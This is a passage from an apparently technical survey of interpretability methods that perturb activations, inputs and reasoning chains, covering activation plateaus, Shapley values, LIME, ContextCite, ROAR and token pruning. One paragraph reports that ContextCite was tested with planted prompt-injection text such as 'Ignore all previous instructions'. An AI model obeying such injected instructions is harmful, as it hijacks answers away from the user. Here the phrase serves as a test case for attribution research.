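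A simplified model shows how much this helps. It has 32 identical layers, each of which normalises its input and adds a vector of length 1 to the stream. In this model, noise that makes up 10 per cent of the stream changes the next layer's output by r × 10 per cent, at right angles to the existing noise. The table gives the noise at the end of the network as a percentage of the stream's length.

| Noise | r | Added after layer 2 | Added after layer 16 |
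|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length of 0.1 | 1 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| 10% of the stream | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Fixed length of 0.1 | 1.41 | 23 | 3.5 |
| 10% of the stream | 1.41 | 33 | 14 |

Matching removes the whole difference when r is 1, but only part of it when layers amplify relative changes, because early noise still passes through more layers. One remedy is to measure the disturbance a fixed number of layers after adding the noise. The noise then passes through the same number of layers wherever it is added, but this measures its effect on nearby layers and not on the output.

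In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added a vector for a concept to one of ten sentences in the input of Llama-3.1-8B and asked the model which sentence it was. When they added the vector at layer 2, the model was right up to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance. Beyond layer 8, it did no better than chance. They attribute this to the model needing several layers to process the vector before the residual stream recovers from it. However, they used the same range of vector lengths at every layer. Since the residual stream vector usually gets longer with depth, the vectors added at later layers were probably also weaker relative to it, which could have affected the results a great deal.

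### Activation plateaus

Real activations are unusually robust to moderate noise. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, perturbed the residual stream of GPT-2 small just before its second layer, at the last token of ten-token texts. They rotated the activation in a random direction while keeping its length fixed. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from an artificial activation, drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones, the divergence rose immediately. They call the flat region around a real activation an *activation plateau*.

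Every KL curve is flat at the start, so the contrast with artificial activations is better evidence for plateaus. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) preferred to measure distance at the last layer because KL curves obscure the plateau. That distance was also small at first and then rose steeply.

A plateau limits what we can learn from very small noise. A model that hardly reacts to a 5-degree rotation may react strongly to a 60-degree one, like the tanh network in the section on curvature.

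### Superposition and error correction

Heimersheim and Mendel were testing a theory about how models store information. A *feature* is a property of the input, such as being in French, that the model represents as a direction in activation space. GPT-2 small's activation space has only 768 dimensions, so at most 768 directions can be at right angles to one another. In *superposition*, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. As a result, the features interfere with one another. If two features' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, then when one feature is active at strength 1, the other also registers 0.1.

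Hänni and colleagues argued in 2024 that a network computing with such features has to suppress this interference, or the errors will build up. One way is for later layers to ignore any feature that registers below a threshold, such as 0.3. A vector of length 1 along a single feature registers as 1 on that feature, so later layers respond to it. If the vector instead points in a random direction, it typically registers as about 0.04 on each feature. Even the largest reading among 20,000 features would be only about 0.15, so later layers would ignore it.

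This predicts plateaus around real activations, and shorter plateaus along feature directions than along random ones. Nobody has a list of GPT-2's true features, so Heimersheim and Mendel moved each activation towards another real activation, which should differ from it in only a few hundred features. The plateaus were shorter in these directions than towards random activations with realistic covariance. They warned that this might have a trivial explanation, such as GPT-2 behaving oddly when its activations are unfamiliar.

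### Choosing a random direction

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, point out that moving from an activation x towards another activation y means adding a multiple of y − x, which also removes part of x. At 30 per cent of the way to y, only 70 per cent of x is left. Some of the measured effect therefore comes from partly removing x (ablation).

They compared five directions at layer 6, averaging over about 2 million tokens:

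- a random direction with every direction equally likely (*isotropic* noise);
- from x towards a random activation with realistic covariance;
- from x towards another real activation;
- the difference between two random activations with realistic covariance;
- the difference between two real activations, neither of which is x.

Directions that subtracted x had larger effects than those that did not. Without the subtraction, real and random activations gave almost the same result, so the subtraction probably caused most of the original gap. Heimersheim has since noted in the original post that he is less confident in its results on sensitive directions. The finding that real activations sit on plateaus is less affected by this problem because it comes from comparing starting points, not directions.

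Isotropic noise had much less effect than the difference between two random activations with realistic covariance. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and most of the length of an isotropic vector lies in directions where real activations hardly vary. As a result, almost any meaningful direction will appear to have an unusually large effect when compared with isotropic noise.

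This had already misled researchers about *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The rewritten activation never matches the original exactly. Gurnee had found that this error changed GPT-2's predictions much more than isotropic noise of the same length, which suggested that SAEs were missing something important. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed the result, but the error no longer looked abnormal when they compared it with the realistic baselines. At layer 6, the SAE error and the realistic perturbations had nearly equal effects, though the match varied between layers.

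Perturbations along the dictionary directions all had more effect than isotropic noise, but only some had more effect than realistic noise. Directions from SAEs that use fewer directions per activation had larger effects. SAEs trained to preserve the model's output did not find more influential directions than ordinary SAEs did, although we might expect them to.

Giglemiani and colleagues used SAEs to build artificial activations. When they chose directions that matched those in real activations in how often each is active and in the angles between them, moving towards an artificial activation had nearly the same effect as moving towards a real one. The output changed fastest after a distance of 21.7 towards artificial activations, compared with 20.6 towards real ones and 26.2 towards random ones. But the plateaus around the artificial activations were weaker than those around real ones,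 so the artificial activations were less robust to perturbation.

### Where plateaus come from

In GPT-2 Large, the plateaus come mainly from the MLPs. Experiments from 2025 used pairs of texts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". When an early activation is moved gradually from one text's value to the other's, the output often stays almost unchanged for a while, then switches abruptly. Holding the attention modules' outputs fixed during the move barely changes this pattern, but holding the MLPs' outputs fixed eliminates it. A version of the model without layer normalisation gives nearly the same curves, so normalisation isn't necessary for plateaus. Some pairs of texts show no plateau at all.

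Each layer makes the plateaus flatter and the boundary sharper, so the pattern builds up over many layers. The MLPs respond more steeply near the boundary, and these slopes roughly multiply from layer to layer. If each layer multiplied a small change by 0.8 on the plateau and by 1.3 at the boundary, the response after ten layers would be about 130 times as large at the boundary as on the plateau. A model can therefore look less sensitive to small noise and more sensitive to large noise when more layers remain after the noise is added, so the bias towards early layers also depends on the size of the noise.

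### Contrastive directions

A better candidate for a feature is a *contrastive direction*, the difference between the average activations for two sets of matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". In tests from March 2026 on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, rotating activations from English towards Mandarin ended the plateau at a much smaller angle than rotating them along the difference between unrelated real activations. SAE directions mostly behaved like the random directions. But the starting texts were in English, so the rotation also removed some of the English signal, and the flaw that Lee and Heimersheim found may have affected this comparison too.

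Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, started from unrelated web text and asked a stricter question: is the model more sensitive to a candidate direction than to mixtures of two candidates? They rotated each activation a by an angle α:

new activation = cos α × a + sin α × ‖a‖ × u

where u is a vector of length 1 at right angles to a. The length stays the same, and every direction removes the same share of a at a given angle. They then assumed that the response depends on

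w1 |v1|^p + w2 |v2|^p

where v1 and v2 are the parts of the disturbance along the two candidates, and w1 and w2 are the model's sensitivities to them. The exponent p shows whether the candidates are special. Suppose that a disturbance of size 1 along either candidate is just enough to end the plateau. An equal mixture of size t has a part of t/√2 along each, so it ends the plateau when 2(t/√2)^p = 1, which gives t = 2^(1/2 − 1/p). If p is 2, the mixture works at the same size as either candidate. If p is larger, the mixture has to be larger, up to a limit of 1.41.

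The table gives the median exponents for Gemma-2-9B and the extra size they imply for an equal mixture. The MELBO method searches for directions with large effects on later layers. Principal components are the directions in which activations vary most.

| Directions | Median p | Extra size for a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| SAE | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Differences between unrelated real activations | 2.02 | 0.3% |
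| Isotropic random | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 1.97 | −0.5% |

The result for contrastive directions held in five other models and with different layers, response measures and starting texts. This result matters for superposition because the response is quadratic when p = 2, and a quadratic function can't single out more directions than the space has dimensions.

The effect is small, however. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think it would be larger for the model's real features, which their candidates only approximate. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. They also acknowledge that plateaus might reflect general robustness rather than error correction. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with a high p turned up some that did not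 otherwise behave like features, so a high p seems necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature.

The SAE results differ from those of March partly because the two tests measure different things. The exponent compares a mixture of two directions with each direction alone, after adjusting for how sensitive the model is to each. A direction can therefore need as large a rotation as a random direction to end the plateau, but a smaller one than mixtures containing it.

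None of these tests shows that the model used a feature on the text in question. Lee and Heimersheim deliberately chose SAE directions that were inactive in the text they perturbed. High sensitivity along such a direction is evidence that it is useful for intervening on the model, as when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim made Gemma write about a poor woman by rotating its activations towards a mixture of "poverty" and "female". Testing whether a direction is necessary for the original output requires removing a signal that is present.

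### How much the location of damage matters

Even when noise clearly changes a model's behaviour, the change may reveal little about which layer the noise was in. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles*, tried to infer the damage to a model from its mistakes. They asked LLaVA-Vicuna 13B, a model that accepts images, to name 175 drawings. They chose one of its 40 layers and a share of that layer's units, then multiplied each of those units' weights by 1 + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise. This changes activations only indirectly, through the weights, but the error travels through the later layers in the same way. Testing 11 shares and 11 noise levels in each layer gave 4,840 combinations.

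A second network was trained to infer the layer, the share of damaged units and the noise level from the model's answers. It identified the exact layer 14.8 per cent of the time and came within five layers 77.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 and 27.5 per cent by chance. Its estimates explained 57 per cent of the variation in the share and 32 per cent in the noise level.

Yang and colleagues then applied the inferred damage to a fresh copy of the model and checked whether it made the same pattern of errors as the target, such as giving related words, unrelated words or no answer. In one set of runs, the errors closely matched in 79.9 per cent of cases. Choosing the layer at random reduced this to 62.8 per cent. Keeping the inferred layer but using the average strength in every case reduced it to 42.4 per cent. The strength of the damage therefore affected the errors more than its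 location did, although location also mattered.

The size of that difference depends on the range of damage tested. The shares ran from none of a layer's units to all of them, and even the lowest noise level was as large as the weights. In the 440 combinations with a share of zero, no units were damaged, so the choice of layer could make no difference. A narrower range of damage strengths would have made location look more important.

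The inferring network identified the first three layers most accurately, at 36 per cent, followed by the last four at 20 per cent and those in between at 12 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that many middle layers do interchangeable work, but allow that the network may have lacked the information to tell them apart. Similar patterns of error are weak evidence of similar functions, because layers that do different things could still cause wrong names when badly damaged. The study also covers only one model.

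### Designing a fair noise test

To test whether a direction is special, a researcher can compare it with the difference between two unrelated real activations, at the same layer and with the same length or angle. Both perturbations then pass through the same later layers, so position affects them about equally. Comparing whole layers is harder, because the noise must at least be scaled to the length of the residual stream vector at each layer, and differences in the number of later layers still bias the comparison.

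Both kinds of comparison need several noise levels, because rankings can change with the size of the noise. When Lee and Heimersheim tested SAEs trained to preserve the model's output, the SAEs' errors had little effect up to a length of about 50, after which the effect grew rapidly. Whether SAEs using fewer directions did more or less damage also depended on the length.

Using one threshold for every direction causes a related problem. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried this but gave it up because sensitivity, measured by KL divergence, varied by a factor of up to about 70 between directions. The least sensitive directions never reached the threshold, and the most sensitive crossed it at tiny angles. They switched to a separate threshold for each pair, set at half the smaller of the two directions' maximum responses. This lets them compare a pair with its mixtures, but comparing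 sensitivity across pairs still requires the full curves.

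## Scoring input tokens by hiding or altering them

Researchers can also perturb the input instead of the network, by hiding a word or a patch of an image and measuring how the output changes. Some of these methods don't need access to the weights, so they also work on commercial models. The score for each part of the input is called its *attribution*. It applies only to the input it was measured on, so a word can have a high attribution in one sentence and none in another.

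### From single removals to averages

Let f(x) be the output we want to explain, such as the log-probability of an answer, and let x_i be one part of the input. The simplest method is *leave-one-out*, or occlusion:

score of x_i = f(x) − f(x without x_i)

Researchers can test a model without a token by deleting the token or replacing it with something else, such as a blank. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes ReAgent, a method that replaces each token with plausible alternatives.

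Leave-one-out needs a separate run of the model for every token. *Gradient times input* scores all tokens with a single backward pass:

score of x_i = x_i × slope of f with respect to x_i

Gradient times input scores a token by multiplying each entry of its embedding by that entry's gradient and adding up the products. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this score as a first-order estimate of the change in output from setting the input to zero. Like gradient times weight, the estimate can be badly wrong when the slope changes as the input moves to zero.

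Integrated gradients, which Yvinec and colleagues applied to weights, deals with this by adding up slopes along a straight line. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start the line at a *baseline* x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or a row of zero embeddings:

score of x_i = (x_i − x_i′) × average slope of f with respect to x_i between x′ and x

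These scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

Shapley values can divide credit among inputs as well as components. Let v(S) be the output when only the inputs in the set S are present. With M inputs,

score of x_i = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [v(S with x_i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes x_i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. Each weight is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before x_i.

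### Two inputs that can replace each other

A small example from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, separates these methods. Let the output be

y = min(x1 + x2, 1)

with x1 = x2 = 1, so that y = 1. We could think of a classifier that flags a review as negative if it contains either of two damning words.

If y = min(x1 + x2, 1) and both inputs are 1, setting either input to 0 leaves y at 1, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 0. Gradient times input also gives each a score of 0, because x1 + x2 is 2 and both slopes are zero whenever the sum is above 1. Yet setting both inputs to 0 lowers y to 0.

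Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) uses the line of points (α, α), where α goes from 0 to 1. The slope with respect to each input is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so the average slope is 0.5 and each input scores 0.5. The Shapley values are also 0.5 each, as they were for two components when either one was enough.

The zeros correctly measure necessity, since neither input is necessary for y while the other is present. Each input is also sufficient to raise y from 0 to 1. As with components, a score of 0.5 measures neither necessity nor sufficiency.

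Integrated gradients and Shapley values do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example min(x1, x2) at (1, 3). The second row of the table shows each method's scores, with the score of x1 first.

| Output and input | Leave-one-out | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(x1 + x2, 1) at (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

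In the second case, x1 is the smaller input along the whole line, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. But removing x2 would also take the output to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

The scores also depend on the baseline. In the first example, a baseline of (0.5, 0.5) already gives y = 1, so both inputs would score 0 under integrated gradients. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that all of them depend on assumptions and recommend that researchers report the baseline and the meaning of "absent" along with the scores.

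Researchers can also search directly for important sets of inputs. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Vedaldi, Fong and Patrick (2019) fixed the area of an image mask and optimised its shape for its effect on the output. In the first example, a search over pairs would show that removing x1 and x2 together matters.

### Fitting a simple model to random maskings

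Another approach is to hide many random selections of words and fit a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present. Each word's coefficient is its score. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a version called LIME:

1. Hide a random selection of words and run the model on what remains.
2. Repeat this many times, giving each altered text a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a chosen width.
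3. Fit a linear model to the outputs, using at most K words.

In one test, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

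The width σ affects the scores. In the example of min(x1 + x2, 1), the output is 0 when both inputs are hidden and 1 in the other three cases. If all four cases have equal weight, a linear fit with a constant term gives each input a score of 0.5. If σ is so small that the case with both inputs hidden has almost no weight, both scores approach 0. LIME can therefore reproduce either answer in the table.

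Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, found the weights that make such a fit produce Shapley values. A text with k of its M words present gets the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from M. With ten words, a text that keeps one word or nine has 70 times the weight of one that keeps five. The formula gives infinite weight to the full text and the empty one, which forces the fit to be exact there. This method is *Kernel SHAP*.

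*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapted the approach to language models that answer questions from documents. The method deletes random sets of sentences and measures the probability p of the original answer. It then fits a linear model to log(p/(1 − p)), which suits such a model better than p because it has no upper or lower limit. Usually only a few sentences matter to any one statement, so the method uses LASSO, which sets most coefficients to zero. In one example it needed 32 runs for a text of 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would need 98.

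With 32 runs, the method matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights and gradients in two tests on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. The first test measured how far the answer's log-probability fell when the top one, three or five sentences were deleted. The second compared predicted and actual effects of random deletions. Both tests delete sentences, as the method does, so they favour it over gradient-based methods. The random deletions also remove about half of the sentences each time, and a sentence's effect may differ when the rest of the text is intact.

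A test in which the cause is planted gives more independent evidence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues seeded documents with instructions that hijack the model's answer, such as "Ignore all previous instructions". ContextCite ranked the inserted text as the most influential source more than 95 per cent of the time.

### Do the scores depend on the model?

Attribution maps for images often look convincing because they outline the object in the picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that an edge detector also does this, without using the model. They proposed two tests. The first is to replace the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and check whether the map changes. The second is to train another model on shuffled labels until it has memorised them, then compare its maps with those of a normally trained model.

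When the network's weights were randomized, the saliency maps from plain gradients changed, as they should. So did those from GradCAM, which weights the feature maps of a late layer by their gradients. The maps from *guided backpropagation*, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients at every ReLU, hardly changed even when all the weights were random.

The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. The bird in one photograph remained visible in the maps after they randomised many layers. But the signs of the scores changed so much that the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. The outline remains visible because these methods multiply gradients by the input. In a picture of a handwritten digit on a black background, every background pixel is 0 and so scores 0 whatever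 the network computes.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome also depends on the data. If a picture contains a single object, a trained model and a random one may produce similar maps because there is nothing else to highlight. Its experiments put several objects in each picture and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the label, and it passed the test along with plain gradients. The original failure is therefore weaker evidence against guided backpropagation than it first seemed. Passing is also limited evidence for a method, since a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

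### Removing the top-ranked pixels and retraining

A more demanding test is to remove the inputs with the highest scores and see whether accuracy falls. The difficulty is that the network never saw such damaged inputs in training, so accuracy might fall because they are unfamiliar. This is the *out-of-distribution* objection. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to avoid it with a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

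1. Score the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-scoring share of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its test accuracy.

If a score is good, removing the inputs it ranks highest should make accuracy fall quickly. To see how much retraining matters, Hooker and colleagues removed 90 per cent of pixels at random from ImageNet pictures. The original network's accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent, but a network trained on the altered pictures reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the original network hadn't been trained on such pictures, which still contained most of the information needed to classify them.

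In tests that retrained the network, gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients were no better than random scores at finding informative pixels, and often worse. Two methods that score many noisy copies of the image did much better. One averages the squared scores, and the other takes the variance of the scores.

The drawback is that ROAR tests a different network from the one whose scores it evaluates. Suppose a network uses only x1, but x2 always equals x1. A network retrained without x1 could learn to use x2 and be just as accurate, which would count against a score that had correctly identified x1. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant inputs. They remove increasing shares of the pixels so that accuracy eventually falls when no substitute is left, but this still doesn't show which of the redundant inputs the original network used.

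*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports another problem with ROAR. Blurring the attribution maps before running the test improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring cannot add information about the network. A different smoothing filter improved it in 74 of 81, and the results were similar for ROAD, a variant of the test.

The shape of the removed region seems to be the reason. On a set of bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 71.0 per cent with half of the pixels removed at random, but 28.2 per cent with a random rectangle of the same area removed. Scattered gaps are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels. The shape of the removed region may also partly explain why the two noise-based methods succeeded, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these tended to remove whole objects.

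### Deleting the words that seem not to matter

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng et al., 2018) introduced *input reduction*, which repeatedly deletes the word with the lowest importance score for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. If the scores are good, the remaining words should be the ones that justify the prediction.

Often only a few words remained, and they made little sense to people. Human accuracy fell on the reduced texts, while the models kept their original predictions. Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, because a model should become unsure when most of a question is missing. They partly corrected the problem by training the models to spread probability evenly over the answers for reduced texts.

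The remaining words are sufficient for the prediction in the narrow sense that the model gives the same answer when it receives only those words, but they may not have produced the answer in the full text. If a model gives the same answer to almost any short fragment, almost any small set of words would pass this test.

### The out-of-distribution objection and the replies

Every way of hiding a token either creates unusual inputs or changes what the score measures.

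| Way of hiding a token | Objection | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | The rest may be ungrammatical or mean something else | Delete whole sentences, as ContextCite does |
| Put in a blank or padding token | The model may never have seen one there | Use a mask token if the model trained with one |
| Use a zero embedding | No real word has this embedding | Check that the model gives a neutral output for the baseline |
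| Put in a plausible word | The new word carries information of its own | Average over many replacements |
| Retrain without it | The new model may use other inputs | Remove increasing amounts until no substitute is left |

Using gradients alone avoids altering the input, but gradients describe only the effects of tiny changes. Integrated gradients evaluates the model at blends of real embeddings and zeros, which do not correspond to any text.

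Another remedy is to make the change as small as possible. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (Conti, Astruc and colleagues, 2025) replaced each token with the one whose embedding was closest to its own. In a BERT model trained on film reviews, replacing rare words shifted the embeddings more than replacing common ones. A ranking based on such replacements would therefore partly reflect how rare each word is. And if the replacement means nearly the same as the original, a small effect on the output does not show that the word was unimportant.

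Shapley values require a choice between two definitions of v(S). Suppose a model outputs x1, which is 0 or 1 equally often, and x2 always equals x1 in the data. We want to explain the output at (1, 1).

- The *interventional* definition fills in missing inputs at random. Knowing only x2 leaves the average output at 0.5, so x1 scores 0.5 and x2 scores 0. This is correct for a model that ignores x2, but it requires running the model on pairs such as (0, 1), which never occur.
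- The *conditional* definition fills in missing inputs with values that fit the known ones. If x2 is 1, then x1 must be 1, so knowing x2 raises the average output to 1. Both inputs score 0.25, although the model never uses x2.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values conditionally but often compute them as if the inputs were independent, which amounts to using the interventional definition. Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions generally agree only when the inputs are independent. To learn what the model computes, we have to accept some unrealistic inputs, because keeping every input realistic mixes the model's behaviour with patterns in the data.

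### Tests on current language models

Researchers still judge most new attribution methods by removing tokens without retraining the model. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies the usual *deletion* and *insertion* tests to models that take both images and text. It sorts the tokens by score into at most 20 groups. The deletion test hides the highest-scoring groups first, which should change the answer quickly. The insertion test starts with everything hidden and restores the groups in the same order, which should bring the answer back quickly. The two tests roughly measure necessity and sufficiency, respectively. The out-of-distribution objection applies to both tests because they replace hidden words with padding tokens.

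A score can do well on such tests and still miss many important words. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaced the top-scoring words with blanks in a hate-speech task. Hiding the words chosen by integrated gradients cut accuracy sharply, but these were mostly a few explicit toxic terms. Integrated gradients missed words that mattered only in context.

The amount of text removed can also distort a comparison between methods. Some tests hide each token to a degree that depends on its score. If two methods rank the tokens identically, but one gives scores averaging 0.8 and the other 0.2, the test removes four times as much information for the first. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adjusts for the expected loss of information to compare such methods more fairly.

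New methods often perform best in the papers that introduce them. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) combines curvature with the KL divergence and reports the best result on all five of its additional measures. The result is more convincing because several of those measures come from other researchers. But a method that scores tokens by how much they change the output has an advantage on tests that measure changes in the output.

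*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that removal tests are unreliable for large language models in general. Unnatural text can trigger unrelated behaviour, such as a refusal to answer. A model may also have learned the answer in training, so that hiding the relevant sentence changes nothing. This is the same problem as in min(x1 + x2, 1), with the sentence as x1 and the model's memory as x2, except that the researcher cannot remove the memory by editing the text. A score of 0 then correctly shows that the sentence was not necessary, but it does not show whether the model would have used the sentence if it had not already learned the answer.

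### A missing word and GPT-5.2

Even a very large effect can be hard to interpret, as Clarke, Karn and colleagues show in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (October 2026). They examined CLADDER, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 each question 100 times, then deleted one token at a time and asked each altered question another 100 times.

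The model answered one question correctly every time. Deleting "hard" from "hard-working" reduced its accuracy to about 0 per cent, although a person would solve the problem the same way without the word. On a nearly identical question about other variables, the model was right only 8 per cent of the time, and deleting any one of many tokens raised its accuracy to nearly 100 per cent.

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models rely on superficial patterns in CLADDER's questions instead of reasoning about causes. Their other experiments support this more directly. Formal causal reasoning requires the background conditions and the description of what causes what, but removing them lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed probabilities essential to the calculation, the models still did 11 to 21 points better than chance. A simple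 classifier that used only surface features, such as question length and the order of the numbers, scored 87 per cent.

Models might also fill in missing information from general knowledge, since CLADDER's stories often follow familiar patterns. The same models scored at chance on CounterBench, a similar test that uses abstract variable names. This result fits both explanations, because abstract names remove both the familiar stories and CLADDER's particular phrasing.

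The correct answer depended on the token "hard" in that exact question, and the 100 repetitions make chance an unlikely explanation. However, three observations suggest that the model was brittle rather than using the word as evidence. The influential tokens varied between similar questions. In the second question, deleting any of many unrelated tokens had the same effect, which would be odd if each had its own role. The shortcut that Clarke and colleagues describe in most detail, comparing the first two probabilities in the question, would still work without "hard".

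Accuracy alone also doesn't show how much deleting the word changed the probability of the correct answer. If the model always gives its most likely answer, that probability may have fallen only from 0.51 to 0.49, which would mean that the model was nearly undecided and any small disturbance could have changed its answer. If the model picks answers at random according to their probabilities, the probability must have fallen from something like 0.99 to 0.01, a change of about 9 in the log-odds. An effect that large would need a more specific explanation.

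Replacing "hard-working" with other words would help distinguish reliance on the word from brittleness. If the model relies on the word's meaning, "diligent" should preserve the answer and "lazy" might change it. If it relies on the exact wording, deleting "hard" should have a similar effect in other questions that contain "hard-working". If the answer flips unpredictably under all these changes, the model is brittle on that question, and the token's score is weak evidence of what the token does. Deleting "hard" also leaves the fragment "-working", so part of the effect could come from the damaged text.

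The finding may not extend to models that reason before answering. On questions of this type, GPT-5.2 scored 74.9 per cent without reasoning and 99.1 per cent with a medium amount. The study's label for the deletion test, "gpt-5.2", does not specify a reasoning setting, but the test probably ran without reasoning, because a baseline of 8 per cent would be surprising for a version that is almost always right. With reasoning, the tokens the model writes before its answer also become inputs, and deleting a word from the question changes those tokens too.

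## Finding the tokens that matter in a chain of reasoning

Many language models write a *chain of thought*, or intermediate reasoning, before they answer. Each token in the chain is an output when the model writes it and an input from then on. Deleting a token can therefore change everything the model would have written afterwards, whereas the rest of a question stays the same when a word is deleted from it. A researcher who scores reasoning tokens has to decide what to do with the later text.

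### Fixed and regenerated continuations

With a *fixed continuation*, the researcher deletes or alters a token, keeps the rest of the chain unchanged, and measures the probability the model assigns to the original answer. With a *regenerated continuation*, the researcher cuts the chain at that token and has the model generate the rest again many times. The score is the difference between the final answers with and without the token.

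Suppose a model has to find the cost of 4 books at $30 each and writes "I should multiply the price by the number of books. 4 × 30 = 120." If the continuation is fixed, deleting the calculation matters a lot, but deleting the plan in the first sentence barely matters because the calculation is still there. If the continuation is regenerated, the model will probably redo a missing calculation, so the calculation scores close to zero. The plan scores highly if the model would often do something else without it, such as adding the numbers.

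Keeping the text after a perturbation fixed tests which parts of the chain the model relies on when it processes the finished chain, while regenerating that text tests which parts determined the course of the reasoning.

### Deleting tokens one at a time

Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, used fixed continuations to rank every token in a chain:

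1. Delete each remaining token in turn and compute the log-likelihood of the text that is left.
2. Permanently remove the token whose deletion leaves the highest log-likelihood.
3. Repeat until only the desired share of the chain remains.

The log-likelihood covers both the remaining chain and the answer in the main version, and only the answer in a second version. Both versions require a lot of computation, since shortening a 250-token chain by 30 per cent takes about 16,000 evaluations.

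In 1,000 reasoning chains for school arithmetic problems, digits and mathematical symbols survived much longer than they would have under random deletion. Pronouns and other words that refer back to something were deleted early. Words that describe arithmetic, such as "half" or "twice", were also deleted sooner than average.

Part of this pattern may come from the scoring rule. The log-likelihood is a sum over tokens, so deleting a token also removes its term. A token with probability 0.01 contributes −4.6 to the sum, so deleting it raises the total by 4.6 unless the later tokens become harder to predict. A token with probability 0.99 contributes only −0.01. The rule therefore tends to keep predictable tokens, and the symbols in a calculation are often predictable. When Singh and Hakkani-Tür scored only the answer, symbols still outlasted pronouns, but the differences between token types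 were much smaller.

They then fine-tuned two weaker models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, on the pruned chains. At equal length, greedy pruning produced more accurate students than random deletion, deletion of the most predictable tokens, deletion by total attention received, or TokenSkip, which uses a classifier trained on GPT-4's labels. This shows that the pruned chains are good for training students, but not necessarily that they contain the tokens the original answer needed. The version of greedy pruning that scored only the answer targets those tokens more directly, yet its students did worse.

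The rankings also changed as the chain got shorter. Scores from the full chain predicted later deletions less well than scores recomputed as tokens were deleted. We would expect this if some tokens duplicate each other, since deleting one copy has little effect while the other remains.

Singh and Hakkani-Tür trained a small network to predict the deletion scores from the average attention that each token received from later tokens, with a separate input for every head. With only 200 training examples, its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the true scores on new problems. A baseline that simply added up the attention worked much less well for pruning, so the useful information is probably in particular heads. Attention can therefore substitute for the deletion score and takes less compute, but the result doesn't show that the attention causes a token's effect.

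### Necessity and sufficiency of a token's internal state

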